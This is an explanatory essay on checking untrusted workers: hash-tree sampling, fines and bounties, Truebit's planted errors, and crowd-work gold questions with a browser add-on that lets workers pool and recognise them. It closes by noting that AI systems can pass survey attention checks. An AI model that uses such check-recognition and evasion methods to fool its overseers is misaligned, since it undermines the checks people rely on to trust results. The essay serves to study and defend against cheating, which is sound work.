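A supervisor can keep duplicates secret while the worker is computing, or decide what to check only after the work is finished, which leaves no secret for the worker to discover. *Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) considers a worker who has to compute a function for a long list of inputs but returns only the results of interest.

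In *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du give the example of a worker paid $200 to try 100 million positions of one molecule against another and report the 100 best fits. If he tries only half, he can still send back 100 good fits. The supervisor could ask him for the scores of a few randomly chosen positions, but he would compute those only when asked. Having him send all the scores beforehand would prevent this, but it could mean sending gigabytes of data.

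The solution is to have him commit to all his results without sending them. He does this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, fixed-length value. Finding different data with the same value is practically impossible. The procedure has four steps:

1. The worker lists all n results in order and hashes them in neighboring pairs. He then hashes the resulting values in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, the root, is left. He sends the root to the supervisor.
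2. Only then does the supervisor choose m inputs at random.
3. For each one, the worker sends his result and the neighboring values needed to get from that result to the root, about log₂ n in all.
4. The supervisor checks that the result is correct, for example by computing it again. It then recalculates the root from the values it has received and compares it with the one it already has.

Murugesan and Du illustrate this with a tree of eight results that begins 3, 8, 18, 7. If the supervisor asks for the second result, the worker sends 8, its neighbor 3, the hash of 18 and 7, and the hash that covers the other four results. The supervisor hashes 3 with 8, then combines that hash with the hash of 18 and 7, and then with the last hash. If the worker had left the second result blank and computed it only when asked, the final value would not match the root.

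The chance that a cheat passes is easy to work out. Say he has done a share r of the work and filled the remaining places with guesses, each right with probability g. A random sample falls on finished work with probability r, and otherwise he passes if his guess is right. For m samples his chance is therefore

(r + (1 − r)g)^m.

If he has done half the work and can't guess, 14 samples bring this down to one in 16,384. The number of results does not appear in the formula, so 14 samples are as effective for a billion results as for a thousand. Small omissions and easy guesses are much harder to catch. To bring the chance of passing below 1 in 10,000, the supervisor needs this many samples:

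| Share of work done | Cannot guess | Guesses right half the time | Guesses right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 33 | 1,838 |
| 90% | 88 | 180 | 9,206 |
| 99% | 917 | 1,838 | about 92,000 |

The last column applies to the search for an alien signal, where "no" is nearly always right. Secret duplicates also work poorly on such tasks, because two lazy workers who both answer "no" will agree without communicating.

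Murugesan and Du built the method into two programs that test how well molecules fit together. One, FTDock, produces about 10 billion scores. With 1,000 samples, the worker sends 0.53 megabytes instead of 20 gigabytes, and the supervisor repeats only one computation in 10 million. A worker who skips 1% of the scores then has about one chance in 23,000 of passing, but one who skips 0.1%, or 10 million scores, passes 37% of the time. That detection rate is good enough for a drug search, because the skipped 0.1% would contain the best fit in only one job in 1,000.

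The tree doesn't show that the worker reported everything he found. He could compute every score and commit to all of them honestly, but leave the best one off his list. A sample would expose him only if it hit that score, and the chance of that is one in 10 million here.

Murugesan and Du also mention a version without the exchange of questions and answers, in which the worker chooses his own samples by a fixed rule, for instance by hashing the root, much as GIMPS's proofs derive their random numbers. But if the samples fall on work he has skipped, he can change one of his made-up results, calculate a new root and get a new set of samples. With half the work done and 14 samples, he needs about 16,000 attempts. Each takes only a few dozen hashes, so an ordinary computer can make all of them in about a second. Even with 1,000 samples, a worker who has skipped 1% of the work needs only about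 23,000 attempts, so the supervisor should either require far more samples or choose them itself.

Far fewer samples can be enough to make cheating unprofitable. TIG, a network that rewards participants for solving computational problems, uses hash trees and random samples to stop them from padding their work with fake solutions. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* gives an example in which half of a batch is fake and three samples expose it 87.5% of the time. Three samples catch light padding much less often, and someone who adds 100 fake solutions to 900 real ones passes 73% of the time. But if he fails, he loses credit for the real ones too, so he gets credit for 729 solutions on average, compared with 900 if he is honest.

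### The cost of judging an ordinary task

Secret duplicates and sampling after commitment both use ordinary tasks. Unlike known-answer checks and ringers, these tasks don't come with answers, so someone has to work out whether the result is right.

When the supervisor checks the samples itself, the extra computation depends on how the work is divided. Fourteen samples are a negligible share of a batch of 10 billion scores. In a batch of 50 hour-long tasks, they are 28% of the work, so the supervisor would need 28% as much computing power as its workers. Sampling after commitment therefore suits assignments made up of many small computations, while secret duplicates suit long tasks with a single result.

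Both methods also have to cope with honest computers that round differently. With a hash tree, the supervisor can accept a sampled result that is close enough to its own, then use the worker's exact figure to recalculate the root. Accepting close results doesn't work for chaotic simulations. Secret duplicates of these simulations would have to go to machines of the same kind, as in BOINC's homogeneous redundancy, which makes it easier for colluders with that kind of machine to get several copies of the same task.

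A supervisor that can't repeat the sampled tasks itself can send them to other workers. But if it sends each task to only one other worker and accepts the result when both workers agree, the check is only a quorum of two, and a colluder who receives a sampled task can confirm his partner's false result.

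## Fines, bounties and planted errors: paying workers and their checkers

A supervisor that checks few results has to impose a large fine for each wrong one it finds. Belenkiy and colleagues calculated how large, using a model in which the supervisor pays a fixed reward for every result it accepts and takes the fine from the worker's balance. The larger the fine relative to the reward, the more false results a cheat must get accepted to make up for one that is caught.

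### How large the fine must be

A lazy worker has a cheap method that gives the right answer with probability a. In the search for an alien signal, the method is to answer "no" every time. The supervisor catches him on a given task only if his answer is wrong and it checks that answer, which has probability

p = q × (1 − a).

In that case he pays the fine and gets no reward. Otherwise he collects the reward, so his average gain per task is

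reward × (1 − p) − fine × p − cost of the cheap method.

Belenkiy and colleagues set the fine high enough to bring the first two terms to zero or below. The condition is

fine ÷ reward ≥ (1 − p)/p.

A worker using the cheap method can then at best break even, and one using a less accurate method has a higher p and does worse. To make a profit, a worker has to be more accurate than the cheap method. Otherwise, the worker can turn down the work.

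Suppose the supervisor checks 10% of results and wants at least 90% of all results to be right. Then p is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the fine must be 99 times the reward. A worker with 90% accuracy is paid for 99 tasks, on average, for each task where the supervisor catches an error, and the fine cancels those 99 rewards.

A lower fine would be enough for many workers, because they could also earn something by working honestly. If honest work costs a worker half the reward, he already does better by being honest at a ratio of 49. But the supervisor seldom knows each worker's cost, so Belenkiy and colleagues chose a condition that holds for any cost.

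A fine of 99 times the reward still does not deter the worker who always answers "no", because he is right far more than 90% of the time. If he is right 99% of the time, p is only 0.001 and the fine has to be 999 times the reward. The required fine grows as the guess becomes more accurate, and it becomes absurdly large for a search that finds almost nothing.

### Hashing the intermediate steps

As a remedy, Molnar had suggested in his 2000 article about SETI@home that the worker also return a hash of the program's intermediate results. Belenkiy and colleagues worked out how this affects the fine. They treat a program as a series of small steps, each turning one state of the computation into the next. The worker hashes all these states together into one short string, for example of 160 bits, and returns it with his answer. To check a result, the supervisor reruns the program and compares the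 strings.

A worker who answers "no" without running the program now has to guess the string too, and he has practically no chance of that. Every skipped task is therefore a wrong result, and p rises from q × (1 − a) to q itself. At a check rate of 10%, the theorem asks for a fine of 1/q, or 10 times the reward. (The earlier formula would give 9.)

| Check rate | Ratio to force 90% accuracy | Ratio to force 99% accuracy | Ratio with hashing |
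|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9,999 | 100 |
| 10% | 99 | 999 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 199 | 2 |

The theorem assumes that there is no shortcut to the intermediate states, so a worker who does a given share of the program's normal computation can get the complete set of states right in at most about that share of tasks. For example, he can halve his work by running half of his tasks in full and skipping the rest, but not by doing half of each task, because he would not produce the right string. The assumption is plausible for most long calculations, though nobody can prove it for an arbitrary program.

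Hashing ties the worker to one exact program, a drawback that Belenkiy and colleagues do not discuss. It would have ruled out the faster versions that volunteers wrote for SETI@home and that the project later adopted. Hashing also does not tolerate rounding differences. If two honest machines differ in the last digit of one intermediate value, their hashes will look unrelated, so the supervisor cannot accept a result as close enough.

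### Workers who check each other

A supervisor that cannot recompute 10% of results itself can give each task to m workers and recompute it only if they disagree. Belenkiy and colleagues first assume that a fraction h of workers always compute honestly, whatever the incentives, and that all the others return the same false answer, as users of one patched client might. A cheat then escapes only if none of the other m − 1 workers is honest, so the chance of catching him is

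1 − (1 − h)^(m − 1).

With hashing, this chance takes the place of p in the condition for the fine. The necessary ratios are modest even if very few workers are honest:

| Share of honest workers | Two workers per task | Three workers | Five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49 | 24 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Methods that rely on agreement alone typically need more than 60% of participants to be honest. Here a few honest workers are enough, because any cheat might share a task with one of them and be fined. Once the fine is high enough, the lazy workers compute honestly too, so the results agree and the supervisor rarely has to step in.

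Duplicating tasks saves the supervisor computing time but not money. If 10% of workers are honest, sending out a second copy of every task deters cheats only as well as recomputing one result in ten, and the supervisor pays for twice the work. The supervisor also has to know h, the fraction of workers who are honest. If it assumes 10% when the true figure is 1%, it sets the ratio of fine to reward at 9, and a lazy worker who computes nothing still keeps about 90% of the reward on average.

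The supervisor can also recompute a few results on which all the workers agree. Suppose each task goes to two workers, 10% of workers are honest, and the supervisor randomly checks 5% of matching results. A cheat then faces a 10% chance that the partner is honest and a 4.5% chance that the partner also cheats but the supervisor checks the pair, for a 14.5% chance of being caught. Belenkiy and colleagues' formula for this mixture gives 22%, because it uses the rate at which the supervisor checks an average group, not a group containing this cheat. A supervisor using the formula would set the ratio at 3.5 instead of the required 5.9.

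### Paying for exposure

If no worker is honest on principle, two outcomes are stable, one in which everyone computes the task and one in which everyone sends the same false answer. Suppose the reward is $10, honest computing costs $8 and guessing costs nothing. If a worker's partner computes the task, the worker does best to compute it too and earn $2, because a guess would lead to a disagreement and a fine. But if the partner sends the usual false answer, the worker earns $10 by sending the same one and only $2 by computing.

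Belenkiy and colleagues break up the second outcome with a bounty. When two workers disagree, the supervisor recomputes the task and pays a bonus to whoever was right. Computing must then be worth more than joining in, which is certain if

bounty ≥ reward/(1 − a).

With hashing, the chance a that a guess is right is practically zero, so a bounty of $10 is enough. A worker with a lazy partner then earns $12 by computing and $10 by cheating. The fine can be very small, because a worker who cheats is sure to lose his reward if his partner is honest. Without hashing, if guesses are right 99% of the time, errors are so rare that the bounty has to be $1,000.

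A large bounty tempts people to create errors in order to expose them. One person with two accounts could receive both copies of a task, return a wrong answer from one and the right answer from the other, and collect the bounty. Compared with returning two honest answers, he gains the bounty but loses one reward and pays the fine. With a $1,000 bounty and a $10 reward, the fine must be more than $990 to deter this, which is again 99 times the reward.

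The bounty also works only if the workers cannot bind each other to a promise. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows how they could do so, and how the customer can counter it, using smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger such as Ethereum that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A customer gives the same task to two cloud companies, each of which puts down a deposit. If the results differ, a trusted third party recomputes the task, and the honest company receives what is left of the cheat's deposit after the third party's fee. With pay of $10, computing costs of $8, a fee of $25 and deposits of $40, two honest companies earn $2 each and two colluders $10 each, but a company that betrays its partner earns $17. The colluders can prevent betrayal with a secret contract under which whoever breaks the agreement forfeits a further deposit.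 In this example, that deposit must be more than $52 if the ringleader offers its partner a $5 bribe. Dong and colleagues respond with a third contract, which rewards the first company to report the plot. The informer publicly submits the agreed false answer, so it keeps its deposit under the secret contract, and privately gives the customer the right one. It gains $22 and the ringleader loses $45. Since each company expects the other to inform, neither proposes a plot. In a test on Ethereum, each contract cost less than $1 to run.

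### Who checks the checkers?

In these schemes the second worker earns a reward even if he finds no error, but a checker who is paid only for finding errors faces the verifier's dilemma. If the fines work and nobody cheats, he spends money on every check and never earns anything, so he stops checking, and cheating becomes profitable again.

Raising the bounty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models with blockchain payments, shows that a rational checker does not check if the probability of cheating is below the cost of a check divided by what the checker gains by exposing a false result, including any loss avoided. If a check costs $1 and exposure is worth $1,000, rational checkers won't check a worker who cheats on fewer than one task in 1,000. A bounty ten times as large only lowers this limit to one in 10,000.

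The same problem arises inside blockchains. Miners, the computers that then added transactions to Ethereum's ledger, were supposed to check each other's transactions without pay, which took time away from competing for the next payment. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a breakdown of the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to miners who had skipped such checks. They conclude that such a network can be trusted only with computations small enough that checking them takes almost no work.

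Their answer for larger computations was Truebit, a market for computing on Ethereum. They considered paying people to check, but a checker could then approve everything unread. Paying only for errors works as long as there are errors to find. So they proposed to pay for errors and to plant some, about one in every 1,000 tasks:

1. A customer posts a task, a reward and a tax that helps to pay the checkers.
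2. A lottery picks a worker. He has already published the hash of a secret random number, so he cannot change the number later.
3. The worker does the task and publishes two hashes, one of the correct answer and one of a wrong answer.
4. Ethereum adds its next block of transactions, whose hash is hard for anyone to predict. Together with the secret number, this hash determines whether the task gets a planted error. Only the worker can tell. He names one of his two hashes as his answer, the wrong one if the rules call for an error and otherwise the correct one.
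5. Checkers do the task themselves. Anyone who gets a different answer commits to a challenge in hashed form, so that others can't copy it.
6. After the deadline the challengers disclose their challenges. If there are any, the worker reveals his secret number. If the error was a planted one, the challengers collect a jackpot and the customer receives the correct answer. If it was not, the worker and a challenger settle the matter in a dispute game.

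The checkers see only a hash, so they have to do the whole computation to find even a crude error. Truebit reverses the known-answer check by planting errors to test the checkers.

The dispute game lets a network that can run only tiny computations settle a dispute over a very large one. The worker publishes hashes of the computer's complete state at, say, ten evenly spaced points in the calculation. The challenger names the first hash that differs from his own. The worker then publishes ten more from the stretch just before that point, and they repeat this until only one step is in dispute. For a calculation of a trillion steps, this takes twelve rounds. Ethereum carries out the last step itself, and the loser forfeits his deposit. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had designed essentially the same method for a customer with several cloud providers, at least one of them honest.

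### What the planted errors cost

If checking a task costs $1 and one task in 1,000 has a planted error, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner wanted several checkers for each task and put the tax at between 500% and 5,000% of the task's cost. Six checkers who each spend $1, for example, cost the customer $6 on top of the worker's reward. Truebit is therefore far more expensive than plain replication with a quorum of two. In return, the customer does not need to trust any participant or be able to recompute anything. On Ethereum, the alternative was for every miner to repeat the work.

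Each challenger's share of the jackpot shrinks as more people claim it. Two challengers get half each, and three get a quarter each, so a checker gains nothing by claiming under several names. But a saboteur can use this rule to drive checkers off, by finding a planted error and challenging it a hundred times, which reduces everyone's share to almost nothing. If the honest checkers leave, he can then get a false result accepted.

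Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose tasks at random and ignore such episodes. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that a given task gets none is less than 0.7%. This defense depends on checkers staying after they lose a jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner admit that they would have to find the right tax partly by experiment, because people may dislike income that arrives once in 1,000 tasks.

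Checkers also must not be able to tell which tasks have planted errors. A worker who wants to submit a false result can publish his secret number early to prove that his task has no planted error. The checkers then know they can't win a jackpot on that task and may ignore it. A later addition to the design gives half the worker's deposit to anyone who reports an early disclosure, destroys the other half, and assigns the task to a new worker.

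In a second attack, the worker exploits the planted error. When the rules call for a wrong answer, he can make his supposedly correct answer wrong as well. By the time he reveals that answer, the checkers have already earned their jackpot and have little reason to check it. The revised design therefore has them challenge either or both of his answers before they know which one he has put forward.

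### What happened to the idea

Truebit's dispute game had more influence than its planted errors. Optimistic rollups process transactions outside Ethereum, post the outcome there and treat it as correct unless someone challenges it in time. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) credits Truebit and a similar system, Arbitrum, with introducing the ideas of outside computation and dispute resolution that these rollups use.

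The rollups also face the verifier's dilemma. Landis (2023) modeled them in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* and found that the dilemma is a significant problem and that checkers need deposits of their own. This is because a checker with very little at stake does better to answer at random and pay the occasional penalty than to spend money on finding out the truth.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposed what its authors believed was the first practical attention test for rollups. As part of the normal posting of results, the system would send random challenges to individual checkers, who would have to show that they were following the computation. This is close to Truebit's idea, but it tests the checkers without planting a false result. The claim to be first, made eight years after Truebit, suggests that planted errors had not become standard practice in rollups. The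 proposal is supported only by a game-theoretic analysis, so how real checkers would respond remains an open question.

### Workers with nothing to lose

Every calculation so far assumes that the worker can pay the fine. If the fine needs to be ten times the reward but the worker has only two rewards in his account, he can lose only those two. At a check rate of 10%, he then earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 of a reward per task by returning rubbish. This is why Belenkiy and colleagues give no work to anyone who cannot cover the fine. An unpaid project can confiscate only credit, which doesn't matter to a volunteer who does not care about the ranking.

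Deposits solve this problem by shutting out people without savings. At $1 a task, a ratio of 99 means a $99 deposit for each task in progress. Hashing cuts this to $10, but a worker with 20 tasks in progress still has to lock up $200. Dong and colleagues note that a cloud provider with many customers would also need a large cash reserve to cover all its deposits at once, and they suggest pooling or insurance. But insurance would have to exclude deliberate cheating, or the insurer would pay the fine meant to deter it. That would require telling cheating from accidents, which Dong and colleagues' contracts avoid having to do. Belenkiy and colleagues would let workers choose the size of their fines and pay more to those who accept larger ones.

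Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, use no deposits. In their minimal refereed mechanism, two workers do the same task and each commits to a hash tree of the entire computation. If they agree, both receive normal pay. If they disagree, the supervisor uses a version of the dispute game to find and check the first step on which they differ, then pays a winner more than twice the normal amount and a loser nothing. A worker whose partner is lazy therefore earns more by computing, and Kong and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is for both to commit to the correct result. They contrast this with Truebit, where workers would still shirk occasionally in equilibrium. The mechanism requires extra computing because each worker has to update the hash tree after every step, which multiplies the work by about 20 for a program that uses a million memory cells. It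 also fails if the two workers can bind each other by contract, or if one person controls both and submits the same false result twice, collecting two normal payments for no work.

### Saboteurs and honest mistakes

The minimum fine does not stop a saboteur. If 10% of tasks are checked and the fine is 9 times the reward, a worker who falsifies every task earns 0.9 of a reward per task on average and loses the same amount in fines, so he can continue indefinitely. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore consider higher fines. If the fine is 50 times the reward, a saboteur who pays his fines from his earnings can falsify at most 19.6% of his tasks without running down his balance. If 20% of workers are such saboteurs, about 3.5% of the results the supervisor accepts are wrong.

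They also calculate that with two workers per task and fines on this scale, at most about 10% of accepted results would be false even if three quarters of the workers were malicious. That figure can hold only if the malicious workers act separately. Both copies of a task go to malicious workers 56% of the time, and if those workers collude, no disagreement would expose them without random checks. Colluders can also deliberately cause disagreements to make the supervisor recompute tasks. One of them pays the fine while the others collect their rewards.

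A saboteur with money from elsewhere can afford to lose some on fines. If the fine is 50 times the reward and 10% of results are checked, each false result that gets through costs him about 4.6 rewards in fines, net of his pay. At 10 cents a task, he can place 1,000 false results for about $460. Whether that deters him depends on what the false results are worth to him. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that no penalty in Truebit can deter every attack, because a false answer may be worth an unknown amount outside the system. They leave it to the customer to demand larger deposits for important tasks. The effectiveness of Sarmenta's backtracking and blacklisting depends on whether the saboteur can return under a new name, not on how much money he has.

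Fines also fall on workers who make honest mistakes. Dong and colleagues treat accidental and deliberate errors alike because intent is hard to prove. With a ratio of 99 and a check rate of 10%, each 1% of accidental errors costs a worker about 10% of their pay. At the 1.5% error rate of GIMPS's apparently clean tests, the cost would be 15%. On an Einstein@Home search where a fifth of the results were invalid, the average fine would be twice the pay, and volunteers would do better to leave. Hashing lowers the ratio to 10 and cuts these losses by almost 90%, but only if all honest machines produce identical intermediate values. A machine that rounds differently fails every check and loses more in fines than it earns.

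Truebit's designers dealt with rounding by having everyone run calculations on the same simulated computer, based first on Google's Lanai design and later on WebAssembly, a standard format for programs that run in web browsers. A simulated computer does not protect against faulty hardware, and the resulting losses are spread less evenly than the averages suggest. With a 1% error rate, a 10% check rate and a ratio of 99, about one honest newcomer in four would pay at least one fine within 300 tasks, and a single fine would take a third of their earnings from those tasks.

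## Gold questions in crowd work, and workers who recognize them

Crowd work is outsourced computing with people in place of machines. A supervisor, whom the platforms call a requester, posts thousands of small tasks, such as labeling a photograph or classifying a sentence by topic, and strangers do them online for a few cents each. Supervisors often use the answers to train AI models. A worker who does badly loses the pay for rejected answers and may lose access to further work, but workers don't normally put up deposits or pay fines.

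The most common check is the gold question, a known-answer check that the platform mixes in among ordinary questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the default settings of Figure Eight, a platform formerly named CrowdFlower:

1. A newcomer takes a quiz of ten gold questions.
2. He then gets pages of ten questions, nine ordinary and one gold. The platform never shows him the same gold question twice.
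3. To count as trusted, he must have answered at least four gold questions and got at least 70% of them right.
4. Three different workers answer each ordinary question, and the platform combines their answers.

A supervisor uses the quiz to decide which workers to admit and the later gold questions to decide which to keep. The supervisor can also use the scores to weight the workers' answers. Suppose a worker who gets 90% of yes/no gold questions right answers "yes", and two workers who get 70% right answer "no". A majority vote would accept "no", but if the workers' errors are independent, "yes" has a 62% chance of being right. The first worker's record gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes", while the other two records together give odds of only about 5.4 to 1 for "no". Sarmenta's credibility scores are based on the same reasoning.

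Sarmenta banned a worker after one failed check. A crowd platform can't do that, because careful people also make mistakes, so it has to estimate each worker's accuracy. A ten-question quiz gives only a rough estimate. If the platform applies the 70% limit to the quiz, someone who guesses at yes/no questions has a 17% chance of passing, while an honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of failing. Even after 19 gold questions, that honest worker's score has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

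In *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (2010), Staab studied spot-checks for cases where even honest sources sometimes make errors. The supervisor sends a source challenges with known answers and uses the results to estimate the error rate of its other answers. More challenges make the estimate more accurate but take up more of the source's time, so Staab added a trust model so that sources with a good record need fewer of them. El Maarry and Balke (2018) similarly proposed giving better crowd workers fewer gold questions.

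### Why a small set wears out

Checco and colleagues list the properties of a good gold set, following Oleson and colleagues (2011). Each question needs one objective, unambiguous answer and should look like an ordinary question. The right answers should be spread evenly over the options, so that workers don't come to expect a particular one. Workers should rarely see the same question twice. The set should be small, because experts have to write the answers and the supervisor pays workers for gold answers that add nothing to the data. The other requirements are hard to meet with a small set.

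The paper's example job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. Getting three answers to each ordinary question takes 6,000 answers, or 667 pages. If every worker takes the quiz and does one page, the job needs 667 workers, who each see 11 gold questions. Each gold question then appears about 73 times, while each ordinary question appears three times. For each gold question to appear only three times, the supervisor would need more than 2,400 of them, which is more than the number of ordinary questions in the job.

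The rule against showing a worker the same gold question twice keeps workers from recognizing a question they have already answered. It doesn't stop workers from identifying gold questions by comparing what they were shown, or one person from seeing the same question on several accounts.

Oleson and colleagues generated gold questions semi-automatically from a seed set of hand-made ones. This gives the supervisor many more questions for the same expert effort, but questions made from the same seed may look alike.

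### Workers who pool what they have seen

The three researchers had first described how workers could exploit the small size of the set of gold questions in *All That Glitters Is Gold* in 2018. Their browser add-on sends a coded fingerprint of each question to a shared server, which counts how often the question has come up among all participating workers. The add-on then flags questions that come up suspiciously often so that the worker can answer them carefully, but it doesn't supply answers. Near-copies count as the same question, so automatically generated gold gives little protection unless the versions differ substantially.

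For the example job, their model gives a chance of over 99.9% of recognizing a gold question after 50 workers. That seems too high. An ordinary question can appear at most three times, so one that appears more often must be gold. After 50 workers, a gold question has appeared 5.5 times on average, and the chance that it has appeared more than three times is about 81%. That chance passes 99.9% after about 115 workers. Even then the job is only about a sixth complete, so the supervisor would collect most of the answers after the gold questions had become recognizable.

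Checco and colleagues tested the design on the logs of two real jobs, in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The first had 336 workers and about 30,000 answers, and the second had 230 workers and about 76,000. In the simulation, every worker used the add-on. Once the add-on had enough data, the workers answered the questions it flagged as well as they had in the real jobs and spent no time on the rest.

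In the first job, the simulated workers could get by with answering a fifth of the questions on each page when the job had fewer gold questions or collected fewer answers to each ordinary one. In the second, they had to answer only half. Their average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% limit in every case. If a page of ten questions has one gold question, a worker who answers only that question and one other neglects eight of the nine ordinary ones, but his record still looks acceptable.

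These savings depend on how many workers join in. If only 10% of them use the add-on, by the end of the job they know only as much as a full crowd would know after the first tenth, and they save almost no time. The attack therefore needs a popular tool, and workers already share information about tasks and supervisors on forums and through browser tools. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Leib Litman found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys. He also found Facebook posts selling worker accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), another crowd platform, so anyone the platform removes can buy a way back in.

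### Do workers neglect the other questions?

Real workers may not use the flags to save time the way the simulated workers did. Checco and colleagues had 244 workers from 46 countries decide whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes complained about size, fit or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group worked without flags, and a second saw every gold question flagged. For the third group, the add-on flagged two-thirds of the gold questions, half of them with high confidence and half with low confidence, and missed the rest.

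The second group spent more time on the flagged questions and less on the others, but overall accuracy rose from 79% to 87%. The third group did no better or worse than the first, perhaps because its members didn't trust the flags.

The paper's charts show accuracy rising from 66% to 89% on ordinary questions and from 82% to 87% on gold questions, but the two labels seem to be reversed. With four ordinary questions to every gold one, the charted figures would give the first group an overall accuracy of 69%, but the paper reports 79%. Swapping the labels gives 79%. If so, the flags helped mostly with the gold questions, as one would expect, and accuracy on the ordinary ones rose only from 82% to 87%.

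Either way, these workers did not neglect the ordinary questions. But they knew the add-on came from the supervisor, which gave them a reason to behave, and they averaged only about six answers each. People who install such a tool themselves to earn more per hour may well use it differently.

Gold questions can also be useful when workers know about them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* deals with tasks such as marking the objects in a picture, where a worker can put in a little effort or a lot. Visible gold questions both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality up better than those at the start alone or at intervals alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. A worker can learn the required standard from a visible gold question, but the supervisor can't assume that the worker takes the same care over everything else.

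### What a platform can do

A larger gold set takes workers longer to recognize but is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work, because an expert's time costs several times as much as a worker's.

They also tried always showing the gold question that had appeared least often, but this made no significant difference. It spreads the appearances more evenly, but the number of quizzes and pages still determines the total, so each gold question in the example job would still appear 73 times.

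Keeping the same workers for longer reduces the total, because fewer people have to take the quiz. If each worker in the example job does nine pages instead of one, the job needs about 74 workers, and each gold question appears about 14 times instead of 73. Workers who stay also tend to get better at the task.

The platform could change how it displays questions so that their fingerprints no longer match, for instance by turning all text into images, but this would mean rebuilding much of the site. It could also measure how long workers spend on each question, but enforcing a minimum time would punish honest workers who are fast, and a cheat can look slow by working on several tasks at once.

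Because three workers answer every ordinary question, the platform can also look for workers who do well on gold questions but disagree with everyone else on ordinary ones. Checco and colleagues point out that cheats could avoid this check by agreeing to pick, say, the first option every time.

### Imperfect checks in volunteer computing

Volunteer projects have the same difficulty with planted tasks. Watanabe and Fukushi wrote in 2010 that producing checks that workers cannot detect was still an open problem, and that without such checks Sarmenta's credibility scores could hardly guarantee correct results. They proposed a revised credibility formula, based on what they called imperfect checking, and a form of credibility-based voting that needs no planted tasks. In their simulations, this voting method took less computing time than the original and was just as reliable.

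If ordinary tasks serve as checks, workers have no special tasks to recognize, but colluding workers may outvote honest ones. Watanabe and colleagues simulated this with 100 workers, up to 35% of them saboteurs, and a target error rate of 5%. The supervisor banned every worker who lost a vote and discarded that worker's earlier results. The error rate stayed below the target even when all the saboteurs always gave the same wrong answer. If the supervisor instead accepted the first two matching results, the error rate exceeded the target once saboteurs who falsified everything coordinated more than 40% of their wrong answers.

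Voting protected the project because the colluders were a minority overall. Each one eventually shared a task with mostly honest workers and lost the vote, and the supervisor then reopened the votes that colluder had helped to win. But the simulated saboteurs attacked without knowing who else had the task. Colluders who compare task lists first, like those in Silaghi and colleagues' model, would not lose those votes. The simulation also assumed that banned workers stay away.

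### What recognition costs the supervisor

Sarmenta's bound on the error rate assumes that workers never recognize a check. The calculation below, which is not from his thesis, extends the bound to workers who sometimes do. Suppose a worker recognizes a check with probability d and mistakes an ordinary task for a check with probability a. He honestly does every task he thinks is a check and falsifies each of the others with probability t.

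He then falsifies a share s = (1 − a)t of his ordinary tasks, and he fails a check with probability (1 − d)t. Without recognition, he would fail a check with probability s. With it, the probability is s × (1 − d)/(1 − a), so the check rate q acts as if it were only

q × (1 − d)/(1 − a).

Random guessing doesn't help him, because d and a are then equal and the fraction is 1. If he flags 90% of the checks and only 10% of the ordinary tasks, the effective check rate is a ninth of the real one. With a faulty fraction f of 20%, a check rate of 10% and 500 tasks per worker, Sarmenta's limit on the error rate changes as follows:

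| Checks flagged (d) | Ordinary tasks flagged (a) | Effective check rate | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.6% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 50% | 2% | 0.92% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

In the last row, a saboteur does best by falsifying about 18% of his tasks, up from 2%, and he gets about 33 false results accepted on average, up from 3.7.

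A missed check matters far more to a cheat than a false alarm. Halving the share of checks he misses, from 10% to 5%, halves the effective check rate, while halving his false alarm rate from 10% to 5% lowers it by only about 5%. A cheat can therefore err on the side of flagging too many questions, and Checco and colleagues designed their add-on to do the same.

The supervisor can't easily make up the loss by adding more checks. To bring the effective rate back to 10% in the last row, nine in ten tasks would have to be checks. If these came from the same small gold set, each question would also repeat more often, and workers would recognize it sooner. Writing new gold questions therefore helps more than asking the existing ones more often.

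Recognition also raises the minimum fine needed to keep a lazy worker honest. If 10% of tasks are checks and every skipped task gives a wrong answer, the minimum is 9 times the reward for a worker who can't recognize checks. A worker with the flags in the last row skips only unflagged tasks, of which one in 82 is a check, so the minimum rises to 81 times the reward.

d is constant in these figures, but with pooled gold it starts near zero and rises as workers report more questions. A patient cheat can work honestly until the flags are reliable and then slack off, so an average d for the whole job understates the damage. The supervisor could check for this by holding back some gold questions until late in the job. A worker who does much better on old gold questions than on new ones of the same difficulty is probably recognizing the old ones.

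### AI systems that pass attention checks

Researchers who run online surveys use a different known-answer check, the attention check. It is a question with an obvious right answer, such as one that tells the respondent to choose "strongly disagree". Researchers don't try to hide it. A respondent has to read the question to recognize it, and researchers assume that someone who reads this question reads the others too. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that these checks were meant for inattentive or confused people, not for opponents who adapt to them.

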